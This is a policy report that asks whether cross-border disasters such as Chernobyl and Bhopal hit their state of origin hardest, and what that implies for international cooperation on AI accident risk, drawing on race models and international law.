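# Cross-border disasters that hit their state of origin hardest, and what they suggest about an AI accident

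## What does it mean for a disaster to hit its state of origin hardest?

Some disasters begin in one country and harm people in others, as when radioactive dust drifts over a border or airline passengers carry a virus abroad. The country where the disaster began sometimes suffers most, but in other cases most of the harm falls abroad. How the harm is divided now matters in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have to judge what they could lose from an accident with a system that somebody else built.

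If a serious AI accident would mainly hurt the country whose company built the system, a rival power could treat the danger as the other side's problem. It would have less reason to fund joint precautions or to slow its own work in return for its rival's promise to do the same. If the accident would hurt both countries badly wherever it began, they share an interest in preventing it. Much current diplomacy assumes a shared danger. Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, argued in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that the two men could do without a formal agreement if they acknowledged that AI "poses risks to both countries". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy report in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended with no formal AI agreement, although US officials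 had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

Formal models of an AI race make the same assumption. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two actors compete to use a technology first, and an actor that deploys a more capable but less well understood version is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant work). It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from an uncontrolled system, C, on the same scale. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model. If C is high enough relative to the other quantities, such as one side's lead and the winner's advantage over the loser, pausing is in each state's own interest.

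But C has the same value for both players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by saying that a loss of control "threatens the developer and rival alike". If the losses differ, the result weakens for the player that expects to lose less. A rival that expects to bear only a fifth of the builder's loss would have to fear a disaster five times as large to have the same reason to support a pause.

A rival country with powerful AI systems can also have accidents. If these mostly hurt the country that built the system, each government has a strong reason to be careful at home but only a weak one to worry about carelessness abroad, which makes domestic rules look more urgent and common rules less so. If most of the harm falls abroad, other countries have a strong reason to want common rules, but the builder has less reason to accept them.

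The AI accident at the centre of this debate is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this is implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both AI systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively cede it.

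Which country would suffer most from a loss of control over AI matters mostly when the damage is great but can still be contained. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). Deviations, the mildest events, cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the paper's example is extinction. If everyone dies, no country has suffered more per head than another, while a deviation is probably too small to move foreign governments. Bounded events are also the only ones that past disasters resemble.

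### State of origin, and the duty not to harm others

The terms "state of origin" and "transboundary harm" come from *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law. The state of origin is the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out a hazardous activity. Transboundary harm is harm to people, property or the environment in any other state, whether or not the two share a border. This report adds the term "bystander state" for any state other than the state of origin, whether or not the harm reaches it.

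The state of origin is normally the state on whose territory the disaster began. Exceptions include a ship on the high seas, where the flag state is responsible, and occupied territory, where the occupier is responsible for what it controls even without legal title. If several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, the International Law Commission holds each of them to the duty of prevention. For an epidemic, the term applies more loosely to the state where the outbreak began, even though nobody planned for a virus to jump from an animal to a person.

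The state of origin can be hard to identify when the disaster involves AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Either country could be considered the state of origin, depending on whether the hazardous activity was building the model or deploying it. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) warns that it may be impossible to link some harmful AI systems to any jurisdiction.

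An accident with a Chinese model could begin on an American server, while an American company is using the model. The recent spread of Chinese models makes this less hypothetical. According to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers access many models. American companies use them too. Yang points out that most AI risk, unlike nuclear arsenals, is not confined to a handful of states and known places.

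The basic rule for a state of origin is that it must not let anyone use its territory to harm other states. Van Dyke (2006), in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*, traces this rule to the Trail Smelter arbitration, decided in 1938 and 1941. Sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had damaged timber and farmland across the border in Washington State. The arbitrators held Canada liable for more than $350,000 and ordered it to prevent further damage. They limited the rule to cases where the injury is serious and is shown by clear and convincing evidence.

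The International Court of Justice put the rule more broadly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. As Van Dyke recounts, the court held that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others. Albania was at fault because it knew of the danger and did not announce it. Later treaties add specific duties to notify other states of an emergency. In 1996 the court described the environmental form of the rule as an established part of international law.

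Under the rule, the International Law Commission explains, the state of origin must make its best efforts to prevent significant harm or reduce the risk of it. Whether it has complied depends on its conduct, so a state can comply even if harm occurs. After a chemical accident at the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough. A state is not responsible for dangers that no properly informed observer could have foreseen.

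It is less clear that the Commission's articles apply to AI. They cover only harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity. The Commission chose this test to exclude damage from states' monetary and economic policies. Fumes and fallout clearly meet it, but a system that crosses a border as data and shuts down a foreign hospital's computers is a harder case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) avoids this difficulty by starting from human rights law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that originate in their territory, and the paper extends this to any threat to life, including one from AI development.

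None of this law depends on which state suffered most. The Commission's articles do not apply if all the harm stays inside one state and no other state was ever at risk. They may still apply when nine tenths of the harm stays there, because the remaining tenth can be significant on its own.

### Choosing a measure

Which state a disaster hits hardest can depend on whether harm is measured in total or per person, both reasonable choices. Suppose a disaster kills 10,000 of the 100 million people in the state of origin and 20,000 of the 1 billion people in the bystander states. The origin share, meaning the fraction of the total harm that falls on the state of origin, is 10,000 out of 30,000, or one third, so most of the harm falls abroad. But the state of origin loses 100 people per million, against 20 per million in the bystander states, so its residents are five times as likely to die.

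Deaths "elsewhere" can be counted for all other countries together or for each one separately. Suppose the 20,000 deaths abroad were spread evenly across twenty states, with 1,000 in each. The originating state would then have by far the highest toll of any single country, but fewer deaths than the others combined. If one of those twenty were a small neighbour of 5 million people, its 1,000 deaths would come to 200 per million, twice the rate in the originating state. The neighbour would then have the most deaths per head, even though the originating state had the most deaths of any country.

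The timing of the count can change the answer more than any of this. Suppose that after three months 8,000 people had died in the originating state and 2,000 abroad. The origin share is 80% at that point and falls to a third by the end. An epidemic can easily take this course, because the virus needs time to travel. Foreign governments also have only the early figure when they decide whether the epidemic is their problem. Radiation poses a different timing problem, because the first deaths occur at the plant, while any later cancers appear over decades and across a much wider area.

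Which state was hit hardest also depends on what is counted. A rich country outside the state of origin may lose few lives but a great deal of money. For a nuclear accident, researchers can also compare radiation doses, which they can estimate even when no one can identify the individual victims. In a pandemic, official death counts depend on how much each country tests and how honestly it reports, so researchers often prefer excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected without the pandemic.

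Costs raise a separate problem because other governments cause some of them. Suppose the invented disaster does $30 billion of direct damage in the originating state and $60 billion abroad. The origin share of cost is one third, the same as for deaths. Frightened bystander states then ban the originating state's exports, which costs it another $60 billion. Its losses are now $90 billion out of $150 billion, an origin share of 60%. Such losses are a reporting penalty when they result from a state disclosing its disaster. Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the measurement. They are real losses to the people who bear them, but they reflect how other governments reacted and are a poor measure of how far the original hazard spread.

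The origin share alone is a poor guide for a rival power deciding whether to care about another state's AI accident, because the rival's concern is the loss it expects at home. A high origin share should reassure other states only if the whole disaster is small. A disaster that kills a million people with an origin share of 90% still kills 100,000 abroad, far more than the invented disaster did with an origin share of a third.

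### Four disasters to test

Four historical cases help test the idea. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986 and spread fallout over much of Europe. It is the obvious example of a physical hazard that weakens, if unevenly, with distance. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas. The gas stayed within India, but the plant was under the control of an American company, Union Carbide. COVID-19, which doctors first identified in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019, is a hazard that copies itself, so it does not weaken as it travels. The influenza of 1918 spread around the world in the same way, but researchers still dispute where it began.

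This report uses these four disasters because an AI accident might resemble any of them. It might be a local failure whose effects fade with distance, a foreign company's product that fails where people use it, or software that spreads from machine to machine with no clear starting point. The four cases need not show the same pattern. Chernobyl did most of its damage close to home by most measures. Both pandemics seem to have killed more people outside the state of origin than inside it, though the state of origin is in doubt for 1918. Bhopal's dead were in India, but no gas crossed the border, so there was no exposed population abroad to compare them with. Whether a disaster hit its state of origin hardest therefore has to be tested case by case, with the measure stated.

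## Who was harmed by Chernobyl, and how did states behave?

The share of Chernobyl's harm that fell on the state of origin depends on how harm is measured and on whether that state is the Soviet Union, which ran the plant in 1986, or Ukraine, where the plant stands.

The accident began with a test at the plant's fourth reactor in the early hours of 26 April 1986. According to Malone's 1987 legal study, *The Chernobyl Accident*, the operators wanted to find out how long the reactor would keep producing electricity after a sudden power cut. They lowered its output, switched off the emergency cooling, withdrew all but a few of the control rods and bypassed the system that would have shut it down automatically. When heat and steam built up in the core, the shift manager tried to stop the reactor, but it was too late. Explosions blew off the roof, and the building had no containment structure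 to hold the radiation in. *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), an assessment by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), reports that the ruined reactor released radioactive gas and dust for about ten days. The wind carried them west and north at first, and later in every direction.

### Where the fallout and the radiation dose went

Caesium-137 is the usual marker for Chernobyl's fallout because half of it remains after 30 years. Izrael, De Cort and colleagues (1996) compiled measurements from across the continent in *The atlas of cesium-137 contamination of Europe after the Chernobyl accident*. They found 33.5% of the deposited caesium in Belarus, 24% in Russia and 20% in Ukraine, or 77.5% in the three Soviet republics together. Sweden came next with 4.4%, just ahead of Finland. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political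 Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a draft economics paper, put Belarus's share at about 70%, more than twice the atlas's figure. The atlas is more reliable because it is based on surveys of the ground.

The state of origin's share of the caesium depends on whether that state is taken to be the Soviet Union or Ukraine. The Soviet Union as a whole received more than three quarters, but Ukraine received only a fifth, and two other countries each received more than Ukraine did.

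Caesium does little harm unless people live near it or eat food that contains it. Researchers therefore also estimate the effective dose, a measure of the overall health risk from radiation outside and inside the body. It is measured in sieverts, and a CT scan gives about 0.01 sieverts (10 mSv). The collective dose, in person-sieverts, is the average dose multiplied by the number of people.

UNSCEAR estimates that 98 million residents of Belarus, Ukraine and the 19 affected regions of Russia received an average of 1.3 mSv each between 1986 and 2005, for a collective dose of about 125,000 person-sieverts. Some 500 million people in most of the rest of Europe received an average of 0.3 mSv each, but their collective dose was about 130,000 person-sieverts. People outside the three republics therefore received slightly more than half of the combined dose.

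The rest of Europe had less than a quarter of the caesium but half of this collective dose, because five times as many people lived there as in the three republics. Collective dose is the sum of individual doses, so many tiny exposures can make up a large share of it. Within the three republics, more than half of the total went to the 92 million people who lived outside the officially contaminated areas, at 0.7 mSv each. The 216,000 residents of the worst-affected land received far higher individual doses but about a tenth of that total.

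The even split also leaves out recovery workers and evacuees. About 530,000 recovery workers, nearly all from the three republics, received 61,200 person-sieverts, and evacuees received another 3,600. Including both groups raises the Soviet share to about 59%. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011) takes a figure of 64,000 person-sieverts for the northern hemisphere outside Europe from an earlier UNSCEAR report. Including that dose brings the Soviet share back to roughly half.

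Doses from radioactive iodine were distributed differently. The iodine decays within weeks, but first it falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. The three republics received about 71% of the collective thyroid dose. The 1.6 million people of Gomel, a Belarusian region close to the plant, received about half the collective thyroid dose of the 500 million people in the rest of Europe.

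The table shows how the shares shift between countries. The caesium figures are from Izrael and colleagues, and the others follow from UNSCEAR's estimates.

| Share of the European total | Ukraine | Belarus | Russia | All three | Rest of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 on the ground | 20% | 33.5% | 24% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Whole-body dose to residents, 1986–2005 | 24% | 9% | 16% | 49% | 51% |
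| Thyroid dose to residents, 1986 | 42% | 21% | 8% | 71% | 29% |
| People evacuated in 1986 | 78% | 22% | 0.2% | 100% | 0% |

Ukraine received the largest total dose because it had five times as many people as Belarus. Per head, Belarus was hit hardest, with an average whole-body dose of 2.4 mSv, compared with 1.2 in Ukraine and 1.1 in the affected regions of Russia. Distance did not reliably protect people, because rain brought down much of the material. The average Finn received 1.36 mSv, more than the average Ukrainian, and Austrians and Slovenes received almost 1 mSv each. The average in Britain was 0.05 mSv. All of these doses are small compared with the 50 mSv or so that people receive from natural sources over twenty years.

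### Illness and death

All the deaths that doctors can firmly tie to the accident occurred in the Soviet Union. Two workers died almost immediately. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, an illness caused by a very high dose of radiation, and 28 of them died within four months. UNSCEAR found no case of the syndrome among the general public, even in the evacuated towns.

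Thyroid cancer is the one clear effect on the wider population. It is normally very rare in children, with two to four cases per million a year. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018) counts nearly 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in Belarus, Ukraine or the four most contaminated regions of Russia. UNSCEAR attributes about a quarter of these, or roughly 5,000, to radiation, with a range from 7% to 50% (1,400 to 10,000 cases). The count also rose because the group was growing older and doctors were looking harder with better equipment. Most patients survive, and 15 had died by 2005.

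Estimates of the eventual death toll from other cancers vary widely. The Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy*, a review by eight United Nations bodies and the three governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. This figure leaves out everyone who received a smaller dose, though people often quote it as the total for the whole disaster. Gronlund, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, included them and estimated about 27,000 deaths, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000, by multiplying a worldwide lifetime dose of 465,000 person-sieverts by a standard risk of 0.057 cancer deaths per sievert. In a 2006 projection that Gronlund cites, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues expected 16,000 deaths in Europe by 2065, not counting the recovery workers.

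In a 2009 book, Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors put the toll above 230,000. Gronlund discounts their estimate because it is hard to tell how they compiled their material, and because they concede that some of the data do not follow Western scientific protocols.

Apart from that book, the disagreement is mainly about very small doses. Gronlund and Cardis assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. Regulators make the same assumption as a precaution. But UNSCEAR points out that studies of adults have not conclusively shown extra cancers at doses much below 100 mSv, and it refuses to project a number of deaths.

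The origin share depends heavily on whether very small doses are harmful. If risk is proportional to dose even at very low levels, deaths are proportional to the collective dose, and about half of them occur outside the Soviet Union. If very small doses are harmless, almost no one abroad died and the origin share is close to 100%. Cancer statistics are unlikely to resolve this because, on Gronlund's figures, a dose of 0.3 mSv would cause only about two extra cancer deaths per 100,000 people, about 20,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway.

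### Displacement, cost and the position of Belarus

Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and resettled another 220,000 later. No other government had to move its residents. The officially contaminated Soviet areas covered 150,000 square kilometres and included 23% of Belarus. About 45,000 square kilometres of Europe outside the Soviet Union had caesium levels above the threshold used to define those areas, though none was as badly affected as the worst Soviet land. The Chernobyl Forum found more anxiety, depression and unexplained physical symptoms among the affected populations. It could not separate the effects of fear of radiation from those of distrust of the government and hardship after the Soviet collapse.

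Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate of $68 billion, in 2019 dollars, for the emergency response and decontamination. Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on Chernobyl in 1991 and 6% in 2002. In Ukraine, the disaster accounts for 5% to 7% of government spending. The Belarusian government estimates its total losses over thirty years at $235 billion, which includes lost production as well as spending. Nobody has produced a comparable total for the rest of Europe, so the share of the cost that fell on the state of origin is unknown. It was probably high, since Belarus lost farmland and whole villages, while farmers abroad lost sales.

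Belarus had no nuclear power station in 1986 and little say over the one across its southern border. The ministry in charge of the reactor type, the institute that designed it and the institute that gave scientific advice were all in Moscow. Because Belarus was a Soviet republic, its losses did not count as transboundary harm. If it had been independent, it would have been the main foreign victim. When it became independent five years later, it had to pay for the damage itself. A high origin share can therefore hide a large gap between the people who control a hazard and the people it harms.

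### What Moscow knew and what it disclosed

The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the accident. Buses then took about 50,000 people out of Pripyat, the town nearest the plant. The government did not warn other countries.

On Monday 28 April a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm. The staff first suspected a leak of their own, but monitoring stations across Sweden were also showing unusually high levels. Swedish experts soon concluded that the likely cause was a reactor accident in the Soviet Union. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that, according to declassified files, the CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden that same day. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked for an explanation and at first received none. That evening Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a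 reactor at Chernobyl and that the government had set up a commission.

The leadership knew much more by the next morning. Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* record that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, heard that day that the situation was "catastrophic", the reactor was practically destroyed, more than a hundred people were in hospital and the radioactive cloud was spreading. The Politburo formed an operational group the same day. The head of the KGB and the party secretary responsible for propaganda were among those at its first session, according to the National Security Archive's *Protocol #1*. Officials meanwhile told the public that the situation was improving, and on 1 May the authorities in Kiev went ahead with the May Day parade.

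Moscow became more open in the second week of May. It invited Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who afterwards said that the radioactive consequences were more serious than those of any previous accident. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke publicly about the disaster on television on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion. He gave figures for the dead and injured, accused Western governments and media of using the accident for an anti-Soviet campaign, and proposed an international system for reporting nuclear accidents quickly.

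Soviet citizens suffered most of the harm from the delay. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the first weeks mattered most, and people could have avoided much of the dose by not drinking fresh milk. UNSCEAR blames the high thyroid doses partly on the lack of timely advice, especially to private farmers who kept their own cows. Officials in Pripyat handed out stable iodine tablets, which stop the thyroid from taking up radioactive iodine, and this cut the average thyroid dose there to about a sixth of what it would have been. Poland quickly gave iodine to more than ten million children. The average thyroid dose there was 1.4 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with 49 in Belarus. Poland also received much less fallout, so the iodine explains only part of the difference.

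The Politburo discussed the causes on 3 July. Boris Shcherbina, who had led the official investigation, told the meeting that the staff had grossly violated the rules, but also that Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, was "potentially dangerous" by design. He reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns of power units during the previous five-year plan, 381 of them at stations with RBMK reactors. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* records Gorbachev complaining that officials had silenced a leading reactor designer who spoke up in 1979, and that the medical services did not even have enough dosimeters, which measure a person's radiation dose. The surviving record of the session, in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*, is marked "Top Secret" and "Only Copy".

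In late August a Soviet delegation explained the accident to an IAEA conference in Vienna. The chemist Valery Legasov spoke for about five hours, and his frankness impressed Western experts. UNSCEAR still considers the conference report "limited but essentially correct". But the Soviet account mostly blamed the operators, although the Politburo had heard seven weeks earlier that the reactor's design was also at fault. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised their explanation and gave the design much more weight. Moscow had gone from almost complete silence to a detailed public account in four months, while still protecting its reactor industry.

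### What other states did

Other governments looked after their own populations first. Sweden measured caesium in food and banned certain products. Several countries took fresh milk off the market or changed how they fed their cattle. UNSCEAR credits such steps, and the iodine given out in Poland, with keeping thyroid doses in those countries negligible. Openness did not guarantee trust. According to a Swedish report that Savranskaya describes, the public was not always satisfied with official information, partly because it kept changing as new measurements came in.

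In May the European Community banned imports of fresh food from Eastern Europe, including from countries that had no part in the disaster or the Soviet attempt to hide it. Malone cites a report that the ban cost Poland $1 million in that month alone.

The Soviet government declined the US government's offer of technical and medical help. But Soviet officials asked contacts in Sweden and West Germany how to put out a graphite fire, and they let in a private American specialist in bone-marrow transplants. Twelve of the 13 patients who received these transplants died, and UNSCEAR notes that doctors thought the procedure had been inappropriate and had contributed to three of those deaths.

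Western media reported death tolls far above the real one. On 29 April, the news agency United Press International carried a claim that 2,000 people had died, when the true number was two. Soviet secrecy made such stories hard to check, and they gave Gorbachev evidence for his complaint about a hostile campaign.

Farmers in Western Europe could not sell vegetables, milk or lambs, and many asked for compensation. Their own governments paid most of what they received. West German law required the state to compensate its farmers, and the government demanded that the Soviet Union reimburse it. Austrian farmers asked their government for nearly $5.5 million. In Britain, restrictions on the sale of sheep from some upland farms lasted until 2012.

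No state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, although several considered it. Malone reports that the European Parliament called for Soviet compensation, Swedish officials studied whether they could sue and thought they probably could not, and Oregon said it would bill Moscow $73,000 for radiation tests. An Italian farmer sued in an Italian court for $730.

Malone considers the Soviet Union "certainly responsible" under international law, because the arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case had set out a duty not to harm neighbouring states. Moscow had admitted negligence. But it did not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and belonged to neither of the main treaties on nuclear liability, so no court could hear another state's case without Soviet consent. A claimant would also have had to prove material damage, but much of the loss came from bans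 that other governments had chosen to impose, and purely economic losses were not ordinarily compensated under international law.

Some governments also worried that making a claim could expose them to claims from other states. The British agriculture minister said that the government was considering a claim but hesitated because it might set a precedent for Scandinavian claims over acid rain from Britain. States with nuclear plants had a similar reason for caution, since the next accident might happen at one of their own plants.

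### The conventions of 1986 and the operators' association

Governments had more success agreeing on rules for future accidents. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted two treaties, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency.

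The notification treaty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety. The state responsible must notify affected and potentially affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then provide more details as they become available, including the likely cause, the size and make-up of the release, weather data and any protective measures. The duty covers reactors wherever they are, including those on naval vessels.

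The treaty leaves much to the discretion of the state that has the accident. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours, and that state first judges whether a release could matter abroad. The IAEA passes on what it receives but has no power under the treaty to inspect the site, and there is no penalty for failing to report. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. The treaty also does not require a government to warn its own people, who suffered most from the delay in 1986.

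Under the assistance treaty, a state may ask other members or the IAEA for help. Those it asks must promptly decide whether they can provide it and on what terms, but they may refuse. The requesting state keeps overall control of the work on its territory, may have to reimburse the costs, and gives the helpers legal immunities and protection from claims. These provisions address practical worries that might otherwise keep foreign teams at home. Neither treaty sets safety standards for reactors or requires anyone to pay for damage abroad.

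Those omissions help explain the speed. The leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a reporting treaty at their Tokyo summit in early May, and Gorbachev made a similar proposal nine days later, so both Cold War blocs wanted much the same thing. The IAEA had also published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave negotiators a starting point. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished both drafts by 15 August. More than fifty states signed on the day of adoption. Each treaty needed only three states to take effect. The notification treaty did so on 27 October 1986, and the other followed in February 1987.

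In May 1989 the companies and agencies that run reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow. Its members share reports of faults and near misses, and engineers from other countries visit plants to review how they work. The reviews are confidential, which encourages candour but keeps the findings from the public. The operators had a strong commercial motive to cooperate, because an accident at any plant could turn voters against all of them.

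### Did Chernobyl damage nuclear power abroad?

Public opinion quickly turned against nuclear energy. In Finland, according to Makarin and colleagues, the share of people with a positive view of it fell from 35% to 22% after the accident, while the negative share rose from 32% to 44%. Italy made the clearest break with nuclear power. Its voters backed anti-nuclear proposals in a November 1987 referendum, and it had closed its last reactors by 1990.

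The worldwide effect is harder to establish. Makarin and colleagues compare the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries that have built them. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on the statistical controls. It fell by 0.7 to 1.2 in the fifteen democracies and by at most 0.3 in the other countries, where the simplest version of the analysis shows no fall.

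These figures show that growth slowed after 1986, but they are weak evidence that Chernobyl caused all of the slowdown. The accident affected every country at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, and American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s, around the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. Reactors take years to build, so cancelled orders could not have caused a sudden drop in the number that began operating in 1987, though delays to plants already under construction might have. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) reports that such delays grew in democracies, and that among democracies the slowdown was greater in those with large fossil fuel reserves.

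*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies of how such accidents affect policy. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats Chernobyl as one of several causes of the industry's troubles. Nuclear capacity worldwide kept rising after 1986, as GZERO Media (2026) points out, but more slowly.

Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil fuel companies to votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. This held even when the researchers compared the same politician's votes at different times. It does not prove that money bought votes, because the donations may have gone to politicians who were already changing their minds. They also found that British members of parliament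 sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy after Chernobyl. Both findings suggest that nuclear power's competitors made use of the accident.

If Chernobyl did slow nuclear construction, the indirect harm may have been enormous, because countries burned more coal and gas instead. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the resulting air pollution led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. That far exceeds any projected death toll from the radiation, and most of the loss fell outside the Soviet Union. The researchers warn against taking the number literally, since they assume that the accident caused the whole slowdown and make further assumptions about which fuels replaced the missing reactors and how the smoke affected health. Like the losses from food bans, this harm would have come from how other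 countries reacted.

The countries closest to the plant did not turn away from nuclear power for long. The CIA judged, in an assessment that Savranskaya summarises, that the accident had set the Soviet programme back by only four or five of the 35 reactors planned for 1986 to 1990. One of Chernobyl's own remaining reactors ran until 2000. Ukraine now gets more than half its electricity from nuclear plants, and the Kennan Institute observes that nations nearer the site seem less affected by the memory of the disaster. Belarus, which received the most fallout, opened its first nuclear power station in 2020.

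## What happened when a foreign-owned plant failed at Bhopal?

The Soviet government owned the reactor at Chernobyl, regulated it and governed the people who suffered most from its failure. At Bhopal, in central India, two countries shared those roles. The pesticide plant that leaked gas there in December 1984 belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, an Indian company in which the Union Carbide Corporation of New York held 50.9% of the shares. Everyone the gas killed was in India, the host state, where the plant stood. The parent company and most of its money were in the United States, the home state, where it had its headquarters.

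### The leak and its toll

The plant made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 42 tonnes of the chemical and set off a reaction that produced heat and gas until a relief valve burst open. Three safeguards should have prevented or reduced the leak, but managers had shut down the tanks' refrigeration in 1982, workers had removed a pipe from the flare tower meant to burn escaping gas, and the scrubber meant to neutralise the gas was on standby. Between 30 and 40 tonnes escaped within about two hours.

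The gas was heavier than air, and the wind carried it southeast into the huts beside the plant and then into the most crowded parts of the city. The public siren sounded briefly at 12:50 a.m. before staff turned it off, following a company procedure meant to avoid alarming the neighbours over small leaks. Most residents learned of the leak when they breathed the gas. When the police telephoned, plant staff twice told them that everything was fine. Staff at the main hospital first heard that the gas was ammonia, then phosgene.

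How the water got in is still disputed. Workers had been flushing a blocked pipe about 120 metres away, and some investigators think the water leaked through badly maintained valves. Union Carbide says a disgruntled employee connected a hose to the tank. Even if that is true, it would not explain why three safeguards were out of use that night.

Counts of the dead differ more than tenfold. Judge Keenan, who handled the victims' American lawsuits, cited estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries in *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986). The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) includes several of the Indian government's figures. The higher estimates come from clinics and medical researchers, including those whose work is reviewed in *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* (2017). The highest comes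 from earlier research cited by McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2023) in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*.

| Deaths | Who produced the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,259 | Indian authorities | Immediate deaths |
| 2,660 | Government of India, by 1988 | Deaths reported in court |
| 3,787 | State government of Madhya Pradesh | Deaths it linked to the gas |
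| 5,479 | Government of India, October 2022 | Deaths in the compensation process |
| About 16,000 | Sambhavna, a clinic for survivors | 8,000 in the first weeks and 8,000 later |
| Up to 10,000, then 15,000–20,000 | Estimates in the 2017 review | The first days, then the next two decades |
| Up to 30,000 | Estimate that McCord and colleagues cite | All deaths in the region |

The low figures are mostly deaths that officials certified, and families seeking compensation had to prove that the gas was the cause. The high figures are estimates meant to include people who died later of lung disease and other illnesses. Nobody measured how much gas each person had breathed, and many exposed residents left the city soon afterwards and never returned. India also barred its medical research council from publishing data on health effects until 1994. The official counts are therefore best read as a minimum,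 but the evidence is too weak to choose among the higher estimates.

McCord and colleagues looked for harm to people who were in the womb during the disaster. Using a 2015–16 national health survey and a 1999 employment survey, they compared people born in 1985 with those born in other years, both within 100 km of the plant and farther away. If 1985 births differ from the rest only near Bhopal, the disaster is a plausible cause. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between Bhopal and other places and for anything that affected everyone born in a given year.

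Men born near Bhopal in 1985 were 2.1 percentage points more likely than other men to report having cancer, about eight times the risk. The gap was 6.2 points among men who had never moved house and disappeared among those who had. Men born near Bhopal in 1985 were also 1 point more likely to be out of work because of disability in 1999, and had about two years less schooling. The share of boys among births near Bhopal fell from 64% in 1981–84 to 60% in 1985, which would fit other evidence that male fetuses are more vulnerable to stress.

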